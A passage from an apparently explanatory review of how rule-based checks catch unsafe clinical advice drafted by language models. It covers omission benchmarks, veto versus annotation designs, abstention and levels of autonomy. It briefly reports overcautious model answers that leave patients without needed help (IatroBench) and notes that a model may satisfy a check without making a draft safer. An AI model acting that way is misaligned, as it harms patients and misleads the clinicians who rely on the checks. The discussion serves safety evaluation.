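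| Model | Recognised, all | Followed, all | Recognised, safety-critical | Followed, safety-critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 63.2% | 86.9% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 50.0% | 93.6% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 41.8% | 89.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 79.4% | 21.8% | 82.6% | 16.7% |

All eight models in the study recognised safety-critical recommendations more often than other recommendations but followed them slightly less often. GPT-5's replies left out or contradicted about 2,570 of the 6,632 recommendations.

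Tan and colleagues interpret the gap between the recognition and adherence tests as a difference between knowing a guideline and applying it. But the text of the recognition test includes the recommendation, so a careful reader who had never seen the guideline could pass. The adherence test is also strict about timing, since a good doctor might ask another question before giving the advice. Human reviewers gave partial credit to about 44% of a sample of replies, a mark that GPT-4o couldn't give.

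These models date from 2024 and 2025, but more recent ones have a similar difficulty. When Chen and colleagues made models ask for facts about the patient one question at a time, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy on MEGA-CDP fell from 75.4% to 45.4%. GPT-5.4's fell from 63.1% to 23.7%, partly because it failed to complete about a quarter of the conversations in the required format.

A high adherence score wouldn't prove that a model was safe either. When a guideline advises against an action, GPT-4o's instructions allow it to count a reply as adherent just for not recommending that action. Suppose a patient who has taken sleeping pills daily for years mentions that she plans to stop tomorrow, and the guideline warns against stopping suddenly. A reply that discusses only her bedtime routine could be counted as adherent.

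### Why omissions are harder to check

A program can look up part of a wrong statement, such as a drug or a dose. To find a missing recommendation, it has to work out which recommendations apply to the patient, search the draft for each one in any wording, and decide whether something else in the draft is an acceptable substitute. The MYCIN group realised that the first step amounts to making the plan.

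In 28 of the 206 NHS patients with a problem, everything the model identified was correct, but it missed something else. A check of only the statements in the draft would have found no errors in the model's list of problems for these 28 patients. Rules can easily catch an omission when one item always calls for another. An example is the indicator for methotrexate without folic acid, which the clinician agreed with in seven of nine cases.

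Checking a whole plan for omissions takes much more work. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) based 100 cases on questions that GPs and other generalists had sent to specialists. They compiled an average of 42 possible actions per case, and three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, for a total of 12,747 ratings. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counts as a harmful omission, and recommending one rated 3 or less counts as a harmful action.

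The models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, so the true share of omissions may be lower. Still, a check that looks only for forbidden drugs and wrong doses would miss most of the severe errors in this study. Wu and colleagues point out that an incomplete answer looks like a complete one to the doctor who reads it.

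Using a second language model as the checker doesn't solve the problem unless its instructions specify what to look for. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on 60 scenarios in which caution could leave a patient without necessary help. One model judge, following a physician's detailed protocol, found harmful omissions in 551 answers. Another, using a general scoring guide, found none in 477 of those answers. Two physicians who used the general guide agreed with the second judge about as well as they agreed with each other, so Gringras attributes the misses to the guide rather than the judge. The scenarios were chosen because they were likely to provoke such omissions, and the judges would probably disagree less on ordinary questions.

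Clinicians also disagree about which omissions matter. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that looks for important facts missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. Two clinicians reviewed its ten most likely omissions for each of 25 summaries. At least one considered 141 of the 250 omissions clinically meaningful, but both agreed on only 71. In 24 of the 25 summaries, the program found at least one omission that both confirmed. The clinicians reviewed only flagged omissions, so the results don't include the share of all meaningful omissions that the program finds.

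## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The systems share a weakness on omissions, but they differ in who wrote the rules, what happens when a draft breaks one, and what the researchers measured. A dash in the table means that the study did not report that rate.

| System | What the symbolic part does | Who wrote its rules | When a check fails | What the study measured | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
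|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital drug alerts | Compares orders with the record | Vendors; hospitals adjust them | Warns or blocks | Dangerous test orders flagged | 65.6% | — |
| MEDIC | Completes and checks pharmacy directions | Amazon's team | Withholds the suggestion | Near misses in live use | 95.1% of past near misses | — |
| MedDEx | Chooses the treatment pathway | Two AI models; researchers reviewed the code | No check on the plan | Agreement with reference plans | — | — |
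| ProCDS | Derives a diagnosis | An AI model, for each patient | Model revises the rules | Agreement with a count of 14 rules | — | — |
| VerClin | Selects guidelines | An AI model | No check on the answer | Marks for answer quality | — | — |
| X-ray solver | Tests diagnoses against findings | GPT-5.2; clinicians audited them | Deletes the diagnosis | Precision and recall | 43% | 42% |
| DIASENTINEL | Compares a report with the record, risk score and guideline | The researchers | Annotates | Planted errors found | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
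| CLIN-LLM | Checks antibiotics and interactions | Not stated | Revises or flags | Unsafe suggestions, against another model | — | — |
| DrugBank check | Looks for contraindications and unsafe limits | Researchers, from DrugBank | Retries up to three times | Answers that pass the same check | — | — |
| Pneumonia system | Gives the model guideline links and rules | An AI model (links); clinicians (rules) | No check on the drugs | Agreement with physicians' choices | — | — |
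| CORE-Acu | Looks up prohibited needle points | Experts | Sends the draft back | Breaches of the same rules | — | — |
| SGLT2 pipeline | Finds conflicts between rules | An AI model | Reports the conflict | Conflicting pairs found | 90% | 14% |
| NHS indicators | Flag risky prescribing | Published list; an AI assistant coded it | Flag the patient | Clinician's agreement with the flags | — | — |

The X-ray rates come from a calculation for one model on one dataset, and the SGLT2 rates concern pairs of rules, not drafts. DIASENTINEL is therefore the only system whose developers reported both rates for errors in a language model's drafts, and they tested its rule-based checks on only 24 cases. Many of the other studies measured only agreement with a reference.

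The rules and the marking scheme often came from the same source, in which case a high score is weak evidence that the rules are right. For example, CORE-Acu used the same prohibitions for its veto and its score, and Fan and colleagues built VerClin's catalogue partly from marking criteria.

Language models drafted rules or links for six of the 13 systems, so a check can contain the same errors as the model it is checking. If the model that got the maximum dose of citalopram wrong in the NHS study had also written the dosing rule, the check would have confirmed the mistake. Review by clinicians is the obvious protection, but only some teams describe it.

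The systems also treat missing facts differently. The X-ray solver counts an unmentioned finding as absent, the tested version of MedDEx fills some gaps with default values, and VerClin has a separate value for "unknown". Shueh and colleagues tell the clinician how complete the data are. DIASENTINEL gives each patient one point for each of four measurements on record (HbA1c, fasting glucose, BMI and blood pressure) and labels anyone with fewer than two points "incomplete", so a doctor can see when a low risk score is based on little data.

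Putting the facts into a fixed form may help more than adding rules. Lu and colleagues compared four versions of MedDEx. Each version used either a free-text summary or structured facts, and either the model or the rules worked out the cancer's stage. Structured facts raised agreement with the reference plans by about nine points on average, and rule-based staging raised it by about two.

### Sorting the designs by the authority of the rules

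Researchers call systems that combine learned models with explicit rules or stored facts "neuro-symbolic". *A Boxology-Based Analysis of Design Patterns for Neuro-Symbolic Medical Decision Making Systems* (Ng, ten Teije and van Harmelen, 2025) sorts 68 medical systems into five architectures that Kierner and colleagues had proposed earlier. It draws each architecture in a common graphical notation, the "boxology", and shows that the same elementary patterns recur across clinical uses. Such diagrams make it easier to compare how systems are built, but they don't establish which arrangement is safer.

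*Neuro-symbolic LLM Integration in Clinical Medicine* (Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, 2026), a review from Mount Sinai in New York, compares results as well as designs. It screened 2,934 records and included 21 studies, all published in 2025 or 2026, leaving out systems that only retrieve plain text. ProCDS is the only system from the table above among the 21. The review sorts the studies into four patterns, ordered by how much control the symbolic part has over the language model.

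| Pattern | What the symbolic part does | Median gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured output | Processes facts that the model has put into a fixed form | 9% | 7.7% to 9.9% |
| Rule-guided generation | Shapes what the model receives or may write, but can't reject the result | 16% | 3.1% to 82.0% |
| Knowledge retrieval | Supplies facts, usually from a knowledge graph, before the model writes | 26% | 3.7% to 125.6% |
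| Iterative validation | Checks the output and can make the model try again or abstain | 40% | 5.3% to 60.5% |

The gains are relative to each study's own baseline, so a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% counts as a 20% gain. Gorenshtein and colleagues conclude that performance improves as the symbolic part is given more authority, and is best when it has a veto. They estimate that repeated validation adds 2 to 88 seconds per query and multiplies the cost by up to 100, though the hundredfold figure comes from a single study.

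### Does a veto work best?

The medians support that conclusion less well than they seem to, because only 14 of the 21 studies gave comparable numbers and the ranges for three of the four patterns overlap heavily. The largest gain came from a system that had no veto and used a knowledge graph to sort patients' messages by urgency. Its F1 score was 0.88, compared with 0.27 for a prompt alone, a gain of 226%, although the review gives the maximum as 125.6%.

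The review doesn't give the number of studies behind each median. For iterative validation, the gains in four studies (5.3%, 20.5%, 58.7% and 60.5%) match both the median and the range. The median of 40% is midway between 20.5% and 58.7%, so no study had a gain close to it. Removing either one of the two studies with the largest gains would lower the median to 20.5%, which is below the figure for knowledge retrieval.

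These four studies also used their systems for very different tasks, none of which was to stop an unsafe treatment. One system answered medical exam questions, ProCDS classified patients by their risk of sleep apnoea, and another linked terms in cancer records to a standard vocabulary. *Neuro-symbolic AI for auditable cognitive information extraction from medical reports* describes the fourth, which connected GPT-4 to a rule-based expert system to extract data from imaging reports. The review praises this system for blocking every attempt to identify patients, which is valuable but protects privacy rather than preventing unsafe treatment.

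The size of a gain also depends on the baseline. ProCDS gained 20.5% over GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning, but only 8% over the older model BERT. The vocabulary system's gain of 60.5% was over a different program, BioFalcon, so it can't all be attributed to the veto. The pneumonia system raised DeepSeek-V3's score for drug choice by 65% even without a veto.

A fair test would run one system on the same drafts with its veto on and off. The X-ray experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest, though for MedGemma-27B the filter was clearly useful on only one of the two datasets. A hospital would also want to compare a veto with a note to the doctor, but none of the review's four patterns describes a check that only adds a note. MedDEx is also hard to place among the patterns because its model supplies structured facts, which suggests the pattern that gives the symbolic component the least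 authority, but its rules choose the pathway.

Gorenshtein and colleagues write that all 21 studies have a high risk of bias, mainly because of weak analysis, such as small samples and no assessment of clinical usefulness. But their table of individual ratings marks only six studies as high-risk overall. In the text, they fault the studies for not testing calibration (whether predicted probabilities match real frequencies), although under their stated method this alone shouldn't make a study high-risk. The two sets of ratings may therefore follow different versions of the criteria. The ratings in the table seem too lenient in places. For example, they rate ProCDS as low-risk, although the reference class in that study came from counting rules.

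The review is more convincing on how these systems fail. Outdated knowledge was a problem in eight studies. In seven, the program failed to match words in a text to its own concepts, as when one system didn't recognise "liver gunk". In six, the symbolic part failed to catch false statements from the model, including a claim that exercise causes sepsis. Building the rules can also be slow. One team needed 18 months of expert work to encode the rules for staging cancer.

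### What share of unsafe drafts a check might stop

To stop an unsafe draft, a check needs a rule that covers the error, the rule must be correct, the program must have the right facts, and someone must act on the alarm. A simple estimate multiplies the four:

share stopped = rule coverage × correct rules × correct facts × alarms acted on

Multiplying illustrative values of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 gives about 0.30, so the check would stop fewer than a third of the unsafe drafts even though each part looks respectable. If a veto blocked every draft that raised an alarm, the last factor would be 1 and the share would rise to about 43%. The share can never exceed the smallest factor, so a check with coverage of 0.6 would stop at most 60% of unsafe drafts, even with perfect rules, facts and doctors.

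| Factor | Illustrative value | What the studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Rule coverage | 0.6 | Simple and elaborate rules could catch roughly 41% of the failures in the NHS study |
| Correct rules | 0.8 | 80.1% for the SGLT2 guidelines; 54.8% for a NICE lung cancer guideline |
| Correct facts | 0.9 | At most 93% of cases in a test of medical calculators; far fewer for lung cancer staging |
| Alarms acted on | 0.7 | Doctors overrode between 43.7% and 97% of hospital alerts, including false ones |

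No study measured all four factors on the same drafts, so multiplying the figures in the last column would not give a real system's performance. The override rates are especially hard to use because they don't separate true alerts from false ones.

The formula also assumes that the factors are independent, but they may not be, since a long record with many drugs is harder both to cover with rules and to read correctly. Suppose rules cover 60% of unsafe drafts and the facts are right in 90%. If the two are independent, both conditions hold in 54% of unsafe drafts. If all the misread facts are in drafts the rules don't cover, the figure is 60%, and if they are all in drafts the rules cover, it is 50%. Some mistakes are also harmless, such as misreading an eGFR of 28 as 18, because the program will still flag metformin.

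A team can avoid the independence assumption by measuring each factor only among the drafts that have passed the previous step. It would first find the unsafe drafts that a rule covers, then the share of those for which the rule is correct, and so on. *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (Dehkalani, Shankaran and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to calculate how often a wrong answer would get through its system, CLEAR-Med. The paper multiplies the chance that a draft is wrong by the chance that a wrong draft passes the coded checks, then by the chance that a reviewing model accepts a wrong draft that has passed them.

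The formula leaves out false alarms, which matter more when the check vetoes drafts than when it only annotates them. If 50 of 1,000 drafts are unsafe and the false-alarm rate is 10%, the values above mean that the check flags about 22 unsafe drafts and 95 safe ones. With annotation, doctors act on about 15 of the 22 true alarms and can ignore the false ones. A veto stops all 22 unsafe drafts, but it also blocks the 95 safe ones until somebody reviews them. Whether a veto is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the errors are and how long the reviews take.

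### Annotate, delete, repair or abstain

Annotating suits checks that are often wrong, because a false alarm takes the doctor a few seconds to read and leaves the treatment unchanged. But it relies on the doctor reading the note. With annotation alone, DIASENTINEL's false statement about rising glucose would stay in the report unless someone corrected it.

Repair gives the model another attempt, which saves work if the problem is easy to fix. But the model may satisfy the check without making the draft safer, as ProCDS could by assuming a missing fact. A repair loop also needs a rule for what happens when repair fails. Without one, the system may release the faulty answer, as happened with the DrugBank check.

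CLEAR-Med allows one repair and then abstains. It answers researchers' questions about a database of 532 newborns with brain injury from a lack of oxygen around birth. It doesn't check care plans, but a clinical system could handle failed checks the same way. One language model writes a database query, runs it and drafts an answer. Coded checks then test, for example, whether the query covers the right group of patients and whether the units and arithmetic are correct. If the draft passes, a model from another company reviews it and can accept it, ask for a repair or abstain.

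The reviewer in CLEAR-Med can't replace a number itself. The first model has to write and run a new query, and the new answer goes through every check again. If the new answer fails, CLEAR-Med gives no answer. It also abstains if the reviewer is unavailable or returns output the program can't read.

Dehkalani and colleagues prove that every answer CLEAR-Med releases has the properties its coded checks test for, provided that the checks are sound and the database runs the queries faithfully. The proof doesn't cover clinical judgements that nobody has coded. They have not yet tested the reviewing and abstaining stages, but in their experiment the first model alone answered 83 of 125 questions correctly (66.4%). It was right every time on simple counts but only 30% of the time on comparisons between groups, so the later stages would have many errors to catch.

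A test of abstention has to count the answers withheld as well as the errors released, because a system that withheld everything would release no errors but be useless. Suppose that 66 of 100 drafts are right and 34 are wrong, and the system withholds 6 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. It then releases 74 answers, of which 14 are wrong. Accuracy rises from 66% for all the drafts to 81% for the released answers, but someone has to answer the other 26 questions by hand.

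A single system could make one repair for a confirmed contraindication, abstain when a decisive fact is missing, and add a note for an interaction that doctors sometimes accept on purpose.

### When the system can place the order

The response to a failed check matters more when a system can act without waiting for a doctor. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* distinguishes between drafting a set of orders for a clinician to approve and placing an order autonomously, and recommends human oversight before any action that is irreversible or has serious consequences. In November 2026, Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a scale with five levels of autonomy. For metformin, the levels might look like this:

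| Level | Liu and Liu's name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The system displays the FDA's advice on metformin |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends metformin for this patient |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order, and a doctor approves it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It places the order itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It starts the drug and adjusts the treatment over time |

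Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries. At A2, the system prepares an order that a computer can carry out, but a person must give informed approval for that patient. At A3, the system can act without such approval. A check that only adds a note can work up to A2, because the doctor can read the note before approving the order. At A3, the order can go out before anyone reads the note, so the check must be able to hold the order.

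A veto may not make up for the loss of the doctor. In the example above, the check misses 28 of the 50 unsafe drafts. Suppose a doctor reading the drafts finds 46% of those 28, the share of errors that pharmacists working alone found in the Singapore trial. The doctor then catches about 13 and acts on 15 of the check's alarms, which stops 28 unsafe drafts in all. At A3, with a veto but no doctor, the check stops only 22. Using both a veto and a doctor would stop about 35. These numbers are illustrative, and doctors may read less carefully when they know a program has already checked the draft.

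Liu and Liu don't treat more autonomy as a goal, and they suggest that level A1 or A2 may remain appropriate. They propose recording what each system may do and under what conditions, and withholding or suspending actions when those conditions no longer hold. Their levels apply to a particular task and action, so a hospital might let a system order a missing kidney test by itself but require a doctor to approve the metformin the same system recommends.
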